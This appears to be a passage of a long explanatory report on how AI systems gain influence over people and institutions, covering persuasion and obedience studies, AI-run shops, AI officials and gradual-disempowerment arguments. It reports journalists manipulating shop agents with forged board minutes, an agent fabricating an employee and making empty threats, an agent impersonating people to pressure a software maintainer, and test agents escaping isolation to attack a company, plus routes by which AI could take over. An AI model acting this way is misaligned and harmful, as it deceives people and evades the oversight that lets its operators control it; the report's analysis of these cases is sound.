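The same willingness to follow advice can help or harm, so an adviser's influence is a poor measure of its quality. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports 736 paired decisions by 46 doctors on questions about skin conditions. The doctors didn't know beforehand that the model's answers and citations would be wrong for some questions. The answers made them more accurate overall but also led them to rely on the model when it was wrong.

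*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a language-model tool that warned clinicians about possible mistakes while they treated real patients at a network of clinics in Nairobi. All the clinicians who answered a survey said the tool had improved their care, and 75% called the effect substantial. These opinions are weaker evidence than the independent doctors' ratings of errors that the study also collected, because people are often unsure what they would have done without advice. Korom and colleagues also stress that the clinics had to work actively to get staff to use the tool, so some of its influence depended on human managers.

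*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot used before consultations with specialists. The researchers checked whether doctors were adopting the chatbot's assessments by testing whether a classifier could tell from the doctors' notes which consultations had involved the chatbot. The classifier did little better than guessing, and the notes showed no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The researchers call this compelling evidence that the doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's output.

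This result is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence that the chatbot changed nothing. If it led doctors to order a scan for one patient and skip a scan for another, the two groups of notes might look much the same. The overall rate of cash bail in Dane County would have hidden the tool's influence in the same way. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare what the chatbot suggested for each patient with what the doctor did with and without the suggestion.

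### Champions, canvassers and a one-pound bonus

A doctor consults a model for help reaching her own conclusion, but AI systems can also be used to persuade people of a conclusion someone else has chosen. They now seem to do this better than skilled people, at least in writing.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, not counting the persuaders. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, to show how people would have answered without persuasion.

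The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since most groups could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters included four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Before a second attempt, 43 of the debaters trained with the AI that had beaten them. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
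|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points. That isn't the percentage of people who changed sides, since someone who goes from 20 to 33 is still opposed. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

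The AI systems' advantage seems to come mostly from speed. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' message length and pace, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. They also made fewer checkable claims, down from about 37 per conversation to 12. Conversations with more claims were more persuasive whether a person or an AI made the claims, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

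This gives some support to Barak and Edelman's doubt that superior intelligence helps much with manipulating people. The AI systems needed only more material to win, not a deeper understanding of their listeners. Still, people can't learn to type 300 words in a second, and the reason the systems win makes little difference to someone arguing with them in writing.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 fundraisers from a firm that had collected for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3p more after talking to the AI and 6.6p more after talking to a fundraiser. The donations were real, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than setting up a monthly payment.

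The effects mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, and 2,782 of them re-rated the policies five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

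How much it matters that persuasion fades depends on the decision. A campaign that persuades voters ten months before an election will have lost most of its effect by polling day. But if an AI persuades a board to sell a factory, the directors can't undo the sale by changing their minds later. A short-lived change of opinion may therefore be enough if the persuader times it well.

The volunteers in these experiments had agreed to talk, so the AI systems had a stranger's attention for a quarter of an hour, which is scarce elsewhere. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that, for mass persuasion, how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. The volunteers also didn't know the person or system they were talking to, and a colleague of ten years might persuade them much more effectively than a skilled debater they had never met.

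The researchers also did not tell people whether they were talking to a human or an AI. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, earlier research has not found that labelling a message as AI-written makes it less persuasive. Such labels may have more effect on cooperation. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment in which bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate in a repeated game, but lost this advantage when the players learned they were playing with bots.

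### Orders from a machine

An order depends on who gives it as well as what it says, so an order from somebody with no right to give it is usually just a suggestion. A persuader has to change what people believe or want, and an adviser has to seem competent and can still be ignored. A manager can get her staff to follow an order without persuading them or seeming competent, because they may think the decision is hers to make or worry about their jobs.

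An organisation can turn advice into something close to an order without changing the AI system. Yasseri and colleagues imagine a system that recommends how to divide work. At first, staff can question its recommendations and a human manager decides whether to adopt them. Later, the recommendations become default assignments, and staff have to justify any departure from them. The system is no more capable than before, but its M would probably rise because disagreeing now takes effort. Yasseri and colleagues also point out that employees may have to follow a system they distrust, or may trust a system's advice without accepting that it has any right to direct them.

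Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2024) tested whether people obey unethical orders from an AI supervisor as readily as from a human one. In one of their four experiments, participants played a human resources officer at a company that had to cut pay. Their supervisor, either a human or an AI system, controlled their evaluations, pay and promotion. Participants first proposed a cut of up to $5,000 for an employee who was a single parent. The supervisor then told them to cut this employee's salary by $4,151, on the grounds that single parents are absent more often, and participants gave a final figure.

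*Employees adhere more to unethical instructions* reports four experiments, with 1,701 participants in total, in which people were less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. This seems to be partly because they thought of the AI as having less of a mind. Their age and general tendency to comply also made a difference.

Both supervisors were equally able to reward and punish, so French and Raven's bases of reward and coercion don't easily explain the gap in obedience. A difference in legitimacy fits better, if people think a being without much of a mind has less right to settle a moral question. People obeyed the AI supervisor less, but that doesn't show that its orders had no effect.

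It is also weak evidence about how people respond to ordinary orders. An order to punish someone for having a child is near or beyond the edge of Barnard's zone of indifference, the range of orders people obey without question. Most of what managers ask for is more like unloading lorries in a given sequence, which a warehouse worker may do when a machine tells them to, even if they would refuse its order to punish someone.

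Yasseri and colleagues cite research suggesting that people find it easier to be dishonest when they give orders to a machine, because an AI system may carry out instructions that a human would refuse. In experiments where people could gain by misreporting the roll of a die, they asked for more cheating when they could give a machine a broad goal instead of explicit instructions. An AI system can therefore change people's decisions without advising, persuading or commanding them, just by carrying out requests they would hesitate to make of a colleague.

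### Ratings of a manager who wasn't there

In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2025) studied how people judge AI managers. They put 556 people into teams of three to solve a picture puzzle and told each team that a manager would give a 50p bonus to its best player. They described the manager to different teams as human or AI, and as male, female or of no stated gender. In fact there was no manager, and the winner was chosen at random.

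People who won the bonus rated their manager as more trustworthy, competent and fair, while people who lost generally gave lower ratings. Winners rated male managers highest, whether human or AI. Among losers, ratings fell most for AI managers presented as female, and this difference was statistically significant for male participants. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) reports further experiments with the same kind of puzzle, in which the manager's appearance also affected the ratings.

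As in the romance of leadership, the winners saw skill in a random draw because it had gone their way. An AI manager in charge during a good year might likewise gain an unearned reputation for competence, which could make staff more willing to follow it the next year.

Inferring obedience from those ratings is a guess. Participants in Cui and Yasseri's study said how willing they would be to work with a similar manager again, but the managers never gave them orders. The exercise took about 12 minutes, and only 50p depended on the manager's choice.

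### What the experiments leave out

People in these experiments mostly decided alone. In a workplace, as in the coups Singh studied, a person's decision to obey depends partly on what she expects others to do. Testing people separately could therefore show moderate obedience where a real office would settle into nearly complete obedience or none.

Experiments also tend to end before people have had time to learn from working with the AI. An employee who uses an AI adviser for a year will see some of its mistakes, may come to trust it only on some subjects, and might eventually forget how to do the work without it, so her reliance could rise or fall. The follow-up on persuasion lasted for months, but most people in it had talked to the AI only briefly, so it can't show what happens when someone consults the same system every day.

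A participant who defies a supervisor in an imaginary company doesn't risk her real job. She also has less reason to obey, because the salary cut won't save a real employer any money. Lanz and colleagues improved on this by using real incentives in one of their experiments, but payments to research volunteers can't reproduce the fear of being fired or the discomfort of facing a colleague whose pay you have cut.

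A large employer could test ordinary obedience more directly. An AI system could write routine instructions for several hundred teams, and the employer could randomly choose whether each team received them under the system's name or the team manager's. A third group of teams would have to receive no instructions, because some teams would do the work without being told.

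## What has happened when AI systems were given managerial roles?

Several firms and at least one government have given AI systems a manager's job or title. None of these cases had a comparison group, so it's hard to say what would have happened without the system. The formal authority is usually easy to find, because a lease, an employment contract or a decree names a person or a company. To find the real authority, we have to ask who could change a price, a rota or a dismissal, and who persuaded them to.

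### A shop in a fridge

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems in real businesses, let a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The AI system, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat service.

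Claudius's instructions stated that it owned the business and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, but it owned nothing. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler. Claudius's email tool couldn't send real emails. If Andon Labs had stopped cooperating, Claudius could not have obtained any stock.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers, and it refused requests for harmful items. Its worst failures were social. Customers talked it into offering discount codes, and it gave some items away. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days. After somebody light-heartedly asked for a tungsten cube, others requested them too, and Claudius sold the cubes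 at a loss. It also passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius for the job.

Claudius set every price, but it set many of them low because customers had asked, which the checkout records alone wouldn't show. By Dahl's measure, then, the customers had a lot of power over Claudius. It had little over anyone else. On 31 March it referred to a conversation with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that she didn't exist, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service, though it had no way to reach one. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

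Anthropic blamed the discounts partly on the model's training as a helpful assistant. It still thought AI middle managers could plausibly appear soon, because better tools and models could fix many of the faults.

### A chief executive for the shopkeeper

In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius got newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5), customer records, a web browser and a display of what each item had cost. It also got a boss, a second AI system named Seymour Cash with the title of CEO. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed Cash's approval. Neither system could pay a supplier, because the researchers wanted Claudius to check with a person before each purchase.

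After Cash arrived as CEO, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of giveaways by half, which suggests managerial power. But Cash also approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount would have cost only part of it. The business did start to make money, but Anthropic suspects this was despite Cash.

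The approval rate may not capture all of Cash's influence. Claudius may have stopped asking for discounts that it expected Cash to refuse, so the influence would show up in requests that were never made, as with the school administrators in Springdale. But the models, tools and instructions had also changed, and staff were getting bored with haggling. Researchers could have separated these causes by switching Cash off in randomly chosen weeks, which nobody can do with a human chief executive, but unfortunately they didn't try it.

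Anthropic gives more credit to a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A third system, which designed custom clothing and other branded goods, also did well, perhaps because its job was clearly separate. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and, as one would expect, tended to miss the same problems. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Some nights they stopped discussing business and sent each other messages about "eternal transcendence".

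People could still overrule Claudius. While staff were voting on a name for the CEO, one of them convinced Claudius, without evidence, that his whole part of the company had voted for a joke name. Claudius then mistook the vote on the name for an election to the post, and announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive. The people running the project took the post back and gave it to Cash. Another time, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It dropped the idea when someone told it that it had no authority to hire anyone.

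By the end of 2025, machines were operating in San Francisco, New York and London, and weekly losses had become rare. But most customers were colleagues who had grown tired of tricking the AI.

### A boardroom coup in a newsroom

Anthropic then lent the system to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where people weren't yet tired of it. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes the three-week trial, which began in mid-November. Claudius started with $1,000 and at first ran on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It kept to its rules and refused to order a PlayStation while only a handful of people were in the chat, before nearly 70 journalists joined.

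One reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced two hours of free snacks. When a colleague then cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, it cut every price to zero. It also ordered and gave away a PlayStation, a live fish and some wine. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

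In this first version, the journalist writing the story had to approve each purchase, so she could presumably have blocked the PlayStation. But she had a reason to let the experiment continue and see what happened, so an ordinary employer would probably have lost less.

The second version ran on Sonnet 4.5, could place orders of up to $80 by itself and had Cash in charge. Cash ended the giveaway, and for a while the two systems refused requests for lower prices. The reporter who had invented the Soviet machine then forged a document identifying the business as a public-benefit corporation whose purposes included fun, along with minutes of a supposed board meeting that had suspended Cash's authority and all profit-making. Claudius warned Cash that the minutes looked fabricated. Cash demanded that one of the board members named confirm the meeting, and said its authority stood until someone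 proved otherwise. After the two systems discussed it further, Cash gave in and everything was free again.

Unlike the plotters in Singh's coups, the reporter had to convince only Cash and Claudius, who together controlled the prices. Cash had asked for the right check but did not insist on it. The case is an unusually pure example of the belief claim, because Cash's power over the shop ended when Cash itself stopped believing in it. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the model lost track of its goals and rules because so many messages had piled up. They also said that it had fewer safeguards than the versions sold to the public.

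A later system did better on a similar test. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes how about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tried to fool an Andon Labs buying agent called Vendo. It rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior colleagues. But it lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and ended up ordering everything the night before the event. One rejected letter is weak evidence of progress, since Cash also resisted the forged minutes at first and gave in only after a longer discussion.

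### Luna's shop

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved from fridges to a shop with human staff. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), it signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month, then gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. Luna was to run the shop, Andon Market, at a profit.

Luna found decorators online, instructed them by phone and paid them, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, citing Bloomberg. It also advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and hired two. When one applicant apologised for not being able to see the interviewer's face because the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna didn't tell the two hires at first that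 an AI would be their only boss. It also failed to schedule anyone for the opening day, though it got one of them to come in at the last minute. Later scheduling mistakes closed the shop for several days, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026).

Andon Labs kept formal authority. It is the legal employer and guarantees the workers' pay, and its team settles personnel matters and, according to Moneywise, approves significant purchases. But Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, described the company's shops and cafés to *Fortune* as having no human decision-makers. That seems too strong for a shop where people approve the large purchases, though it may be fair for small ones, such as candles.

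The clerks' accounts are more useful than the legal position or the founder's description. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes reports by *SFGATE* and *IEEE Spectrum*, describes a clerk who sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna has also mistaken an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and repeatedly asked him to remove it. He says it's almost as if he were running the shop alongside an AI with a checklist. But he also calls Luna a decent manager, mainly because it is flexible about time off. Pirate Wires (2026) quotes an employee who called his AI supervisor "a damn near non-entity" and the job the easiest he'd ever had.

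Luna's orders have some effect, but the clerk decides which ones to follow. He does follow the rule that customers must buy through Luna. A visitor who wanted a soft drink had to order it from Luna by telephone, even though the clerk was standing at the counter. That looks like real influence over how people spend their day, although Andon Labs may have insisted on the rule for the experiment.

### Who fired the late employee?

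In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and said that as far as it knew, no AI boss had fired a person before. The headlines credited Luna. Several reports also give the sequence of events, which makes it possible to say who did what:

| Step | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Writing the attendance policy | Luna |
| Noticing that Luna had stopped applying it | Andon Labs |
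| Finding the policy again | Luna, when Andon Labs asked |
| Pointing out that earlier warnings existed | Andon Labs |
| Recommending a formal warning | Luna |
| Recommending dismissal | Luna, after more prompting |
| Reviewing the recommendation and carrying it out | Andon Labs |

The policy called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and allowed dismissal if they continued. Luna formally logged only 6 of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed, which summarises an article in The Decoder. The worker had also charged snacks to the company's card and left the shop floor without permission. Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the policy and then, as The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports, to consider whether this employee was "really the right fit". Luna could probably infer from that question that the owners had dismissal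 in mind, but its first recommendation was only a warning, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*.

Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, concludes that Luna did not decide to fire the worker on its own. That seems right, but the evidence for Luna's power may be stronger in the weeks before the dismissal. Petersson said that a human boss would have fired the worker much sooner. If so, the worker kept the job for some weeks because Luna was in charge, which made a real difference to the worker's life even if it happened because Luna forgot its own rules. Andon Labs could have stepped in at any time, but it seems to have held back to see what Luna would do.

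Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other AI models and said that the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones would have been more hesitant. Replaying a decision is a useful test that can't be run on human managers. It would be more informative to keep the same model and change the prompts. If Luna never dismissed anyone without a reminder, or forgave the worker when the question leaned the other way, the decision was mostly Andon Labs'. Press reports disagree about which model Luna was using by then (Stan named Claude Sonnet 4.6, and The Star named the newer Opus 4.8), so it is hard to say how much a better model would change its behaviour.

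Andon Labs also has a stake in the story. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the start-up. The founders say they want to find out what such systems can do before others deploy them. Both could be true, and Andon Labs did publish the unflattering details.

The shop has done badly as a business. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna predicted in April that it would make a profit within three months, but its owners thought this unlikely. By September the original $100,000 was down to $60,000, and sales were well below the cost of running the AI. Luna may have overestimated its own abilities, as the human volunteers in Weidmann and colleagues' experiment did. Andon Labs has since opened a waiting list for software that would let other people hand their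 businesses over to AI agents, so there may soon be more cases to compare.

### A minister and a director

Unlike Luna, which has a good deal of work and an informal title, some AI systems have a grand title but less clear duties. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister who would take charge of public procurement, and promised that this would rid public tenders of corruption. Until then Diella had been an assistant on the government's website for public services. The decree that set up the post made Rama responsible for creating the virtual minister and for how it works, so he has the formal authority.

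Whether Diella has any real authority depends on how tenders are decided. If officials write a specification that only one company can meet, they have settled the contract before any software scores the bids. If Diella applies a fixed formula to bids that officials can't tamper with, those officials lose some power, but much of it goes to whoever wrote the formula. The best evidence would be a series of tenders in which officials recorded their own choice before they saw Diella's. If Diella's choice usually prevailed when the two differed, and Rama's government didn't reverse it, Diella would have some real authority.

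Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further in granting formal authority in October 2025, when it gave an AI system called SKAI a vote on its board. But others may control how SKAI votes. If the fund's managers choose the papers SKAI analyses, and those papers reliably determine its votes, the managers have in effect gained a vote. The state, which owns the fund, can presumably have SKAI altered or removed.

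SKAI could be matching its votes to the expected outcome, so even a perfect record of voting with the winning side would be weak evidence of power. Stronger evidence would be SKAI casting the deciding vote against the managers' wishes, or its analysis changing other directors' minds. A consultant's report can also change directors' minds, so that kind of influence doesn't require a board seat.

### Software with no title

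Software does much of its managerial work without holding a managerial title. In its 2025 employer survey, the OECD asked more than 6,000 managers in six countries about algorithmic management, meaning software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. About 90% of the American firms used at least one such tool, compared with 79% on average in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. These figures cover tools ranging from shift planners to systems that rate performance, and they don't measure how often the tools change decisions. More than a quarter of the managers worried that it was unclear who was accountable when a tool got something wrong.

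Futurism described a system at Amazon that tracked how long warehouse workers spent "off task" and was part of an automated process for firing them. One critic said that workers felt they were being supervised by robots. By Lazar's test, the software might have power over these workers, since it affects them a great deal. But suppose a firm tells its software to flag the slowest 5% of 1,000 workers for dismissal. The software flags 50 people, or 100 if the firm changes the setting to 10%. The firm decides how many people to dismiss and chooses the measure of speed that the software uses to select them.

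In that example nearly all of the power belongs to the firm. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, similarly argues that AI agents move power within an organisation to whoever controls their goals and permissions. He proposes using decision logs, interviews and maps of who deals with whom to measure how far an organisation's real lines of authority differ from its official ones, but he hasn't yet tested the method.

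His argument is right about Luna, whose goals, budget and memory all came from Andon Labs. It fits less well when the people who control a system's settings don't know what those settings will do. In a case from 2018, a worker named Diallo lost his job because a former manager had failed to renew his contract on a new computer system, and other automated systems then carried out the dismissal. The Conversation reports that his current managers could neither explain the dismissal nor overrule it. They had lost power, but it's hard to name anyone who had gained it, because nobody at the company wanted him to go. The author blames poor design and a lack of intelligence in the software. A modern AI system might well have noticed the mistake, but it might also have made the dismissal sound more reasonable.

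The software's vendor may also have part of the power, since a firm that buys a rating system may be able to change a threshold but not how the system scores people. The law may come to reflect this. *From Hire to Fire* suggests that both the business using such a system and the vendor that designs it could be liable for harm when no human oversees its decisions.

Lawmakers have mostly tried to put a person back in charge. California's "No Robo Bosses" bill would have required human oversight when employers promote, demote, discipline or fire people (Fortune, 2025), but the governor vetoed it in October 2025. Luna's dismissal of the late worker would probably have satisfied such a rule, because people reviewed it. A manager who asked a chatbot whether to fire someone and then signed the letter, a habit Gilman (2025) warned about, might also have satisfied it. Requiring human oversight gives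 a person the formal authority, but an overloaded manager may still sign whatever the system proposes.

Giving the people affected a way to object may help more. University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes a study of ClueBot, a program that looks for vandalism on Wikipedia and can overrule human editors. The researchers analysed weeks of public debate while Wikipedia was deciding whether to approve it. Editors pushed back, and the developers refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its judgements. The editors could win these changes partly because the site depends on their volunteer work and they could argue with the developers in public, whereas a warehouse worker who objects to a productivity score has much less bargaining power.

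## How could AI systems gain influence over institutions?

Andon Labs could have cancelled Luna's credit card on any day of its experiment, and Albania's prime minister can presumably dismiss his AI minister. Writers on the risks of AI worry more about influence that people couldn't easily take back. An AI system might gain it by any of five routes, each of which depends on different people going along with it:

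| Route | Kind of power | Whose belief or consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions handed over step by step | social (real authority without formal authority) | managers and officials who keep delegating |
| Money and trade | social (bargaining power) | sellers, workers, banks and the legal owner of the money |
| Persuasion or impersonation | social | the person who receives the message |
| Technical access | technical | nobody's, once the system has got in |
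| Making human cooperation unnecessary | technical, in place of social | at first, the people who build and own the machines |

The routes overlap. An AI system may get a password by persuading someone to share it, and a firm that lets a system do its purchasing has also given it money to spend.

### Decisions handed over one at a time

A firm that lets software choose its suppliers this year may let it set prices next year and approve budgets the year after. Each time, managers only have to think that delegating will save money or get better results, and nobody has to believe that the software has a right to decide. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies in this way, even if no AI system deliberately seeks power and each one does what its users ask.

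Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well, and give two reasons for it. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking and boycotting companies. The systems also need people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has reason not to ruin them all. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, so the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people more than votes do, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

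If AI systems do most of the work, strikes and boycotts protect people less. A strike has little force against an employer who can manage without the strikers, and people without wages can't do much harm by boycotting a product. The closest existing parallel is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people and tends to be less responsive to them. This is probably the best historical evidence for the argument, but it isn't decisive, because Norway has a great deal of oil and has remained a democracy.

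Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and sharing the money among citizens would only move the problem from the economy to the government. Citizens would rely on payments from a state that no longer needed them, and the companies could spend some of their growing profits on lobbying the government.

### Would the people in charge notice?

Shareholders, directors and ministers usually like having power, and critics of this argument expect them to notice if they are losing it. Before changing how a company works, they could ask an AI adviser whether the change would leave them without control, and vote against it if the answer was yes. They wouldn't have to coordinate, because each would be protecting their own position. If a few organisations escaped human control anyway, everybody else could use the courts against them. The critics assume that the advisers are honest and loyal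 to the people they advise, which is fair here because Kulveit and colleagues claim that making individual AI systems do what people intend would not be enough to prevent the problem.

Defenders of the argument answer that cautious firms would lose ground to less cautious competitors. Suppose one firm tells its AI systems to make it as powerful as possible, while a rival of the same size gives the same instruction but adds that people must stay in charge. The rival has an extra constraint, so it should fall behind. How far depends on how much the constraint slows its growth. If it lowers growth from 10% a year to 9%, the other firm will be only 20% larger after 20 years. If it lowers growth from 20% to 10%, the other firm will be nearly six times as large.

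Even then, the smaller firm might survive, and the larger one would still have shareholders. They could stop making decisions about how it operates and still decide how to spend the profits. So the critics seem to be right that many owners would keep a good deal of power. Their reply applies much less to people who own very little. People whose influence came from their work would lose it even if shareholders kept all their rights, and they have no board seat to object from.

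Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects more people than just owners to resist. He complains that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse, and depict a society heading for catastrophe without meaningful opposition. New technologies have usually provoked conflict, which has changed how people used them. The Wikipedia editors who won limits on ClueBot's authority are a small example. He seems right that people would resist, but he doesn't show that they would win. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about strikes and taxes, resistance would become less effective the longer people waited.

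Delegation can also be harmless. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people can delegate a lot and still keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A bank that lets software approve loans has given up little control if it could return to human loan officers within a month. It has given up much more if it dismissed its loan officers ten years ago and has nobody left who could check the software, even though its directors have the same legal powers in both cases.

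### Money and trade

An AI system with money can hire people even if they don't think it has any right to command them, as Luna did with its decorators. A seller doesn't need to know that the buyer is an AI system, but banks and courts have to treat the payment as valid.

Luna is also the best evidence about this route, but its shop lost money, and a buyer that keeps losing money soon has none left to spend. The main objection is that the money belongs to somebody else. A person or company has to hold the account and sign the lease, and can close the account if the system spends badly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems might eventually, in effect, own themselves, and they cite earlier speculation about automated companies that form a self-sufficient part of the economy. Legislators and courts could still refuse to recognise such companies' property, though that would become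 harder if many people's pensions depended on the companies.

Trade can also hurt people who never deal with an AI system. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI-run businesses could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose people's incomes rise by 2% a year while the price of energy rises by 10%. After ten years, their income would buy less than half as much energy. They would be able to do less, but nobody would have power over them in Dahl's sense, because nobody would have ordered them to use less energy.

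### Persuasion and false identities

An AI system that impersonates a manager relies on the legitimacy the manager already has. Persuasion has to change what the listener believes or wants, whereas impersonation works by misleading the listener about who is speaking. An employee who receives a forged order in her manager's name may fully accept the manager's right to give it and be wrong only about who sent it. People were less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one, but that reluctance won't protect them if they think the AI supervisor is human.

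In tests that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2026, an AI agent used false identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept its code. A maintainer decides which changes go into a program that anyone may use, and so has both formal and real authority over it. The agent could write the code without help, but it needed the maintainer's consent to add it to the project. The maintainer refused, so on that occasion the agent's technical ability did not give it social power.

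We can't tell from one refusal how often such attempts would fail. If each of 100 maintainers had a 95% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would accept would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. But their decisions aren't independent, because a maintainer who becomes suspicious can warn the others. False identities are most useful against someone who decides alone. A company is much harder to fool if it requires two people to approve a payment and has one of them phone the person who supposedly requested it.

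The best evidence for ordinary persuasion comes from experiments in which AI systems beat champion debaters, though most of the effect faded. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI systems would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The fundraising experiment, in which an AI system did better than professionals, is slight evidence against that prediction. But people in that experiment gave up only a few pence, and a director asked by a stranger to sell a factory has far more reason to check what she is told.

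### Technical access

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents did not need anyone at Hugging Face to believe or agree to anything. AI systems had already carried out similar attacks in AISI's simulated networks, but this one affected a real company.

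The messages suggest that the agents may also have influenced one another. But if many of the 700 agents that attacked ran on the same model and had the same task, they might have done so without any messages. To measure the messages' effect, investigators would need to see how many agents attacked in a similar group that couldn't exchange messages. Taking part wasn't automatic, though, since roughly 500 agents didn't join.

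Getting into an institution's computers is also different from influencing what it decides. METR thought the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them, so they may not have wanted to change anything about Hugging Face. The attack did affect two companies' decisions, but not in ways that helped the agents. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents. Similarly, in Dahl's example, a boy goes swimming because his father told him to mow the lawn.

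An intruder would have to do more than gain access to have lasting influence. It might alter the figures a board relies on, so that the directors make the decision it wants but believe the decision was their own. Or it might threaten to publish private files, which is social power again, because the threat works only if somebody gives in. Once people discover an intrusion, they can disconnect machines and restore records from old copies, which is the main reason to doubt that technical access alone would let an AI system run an institution for long.

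### From capability to power

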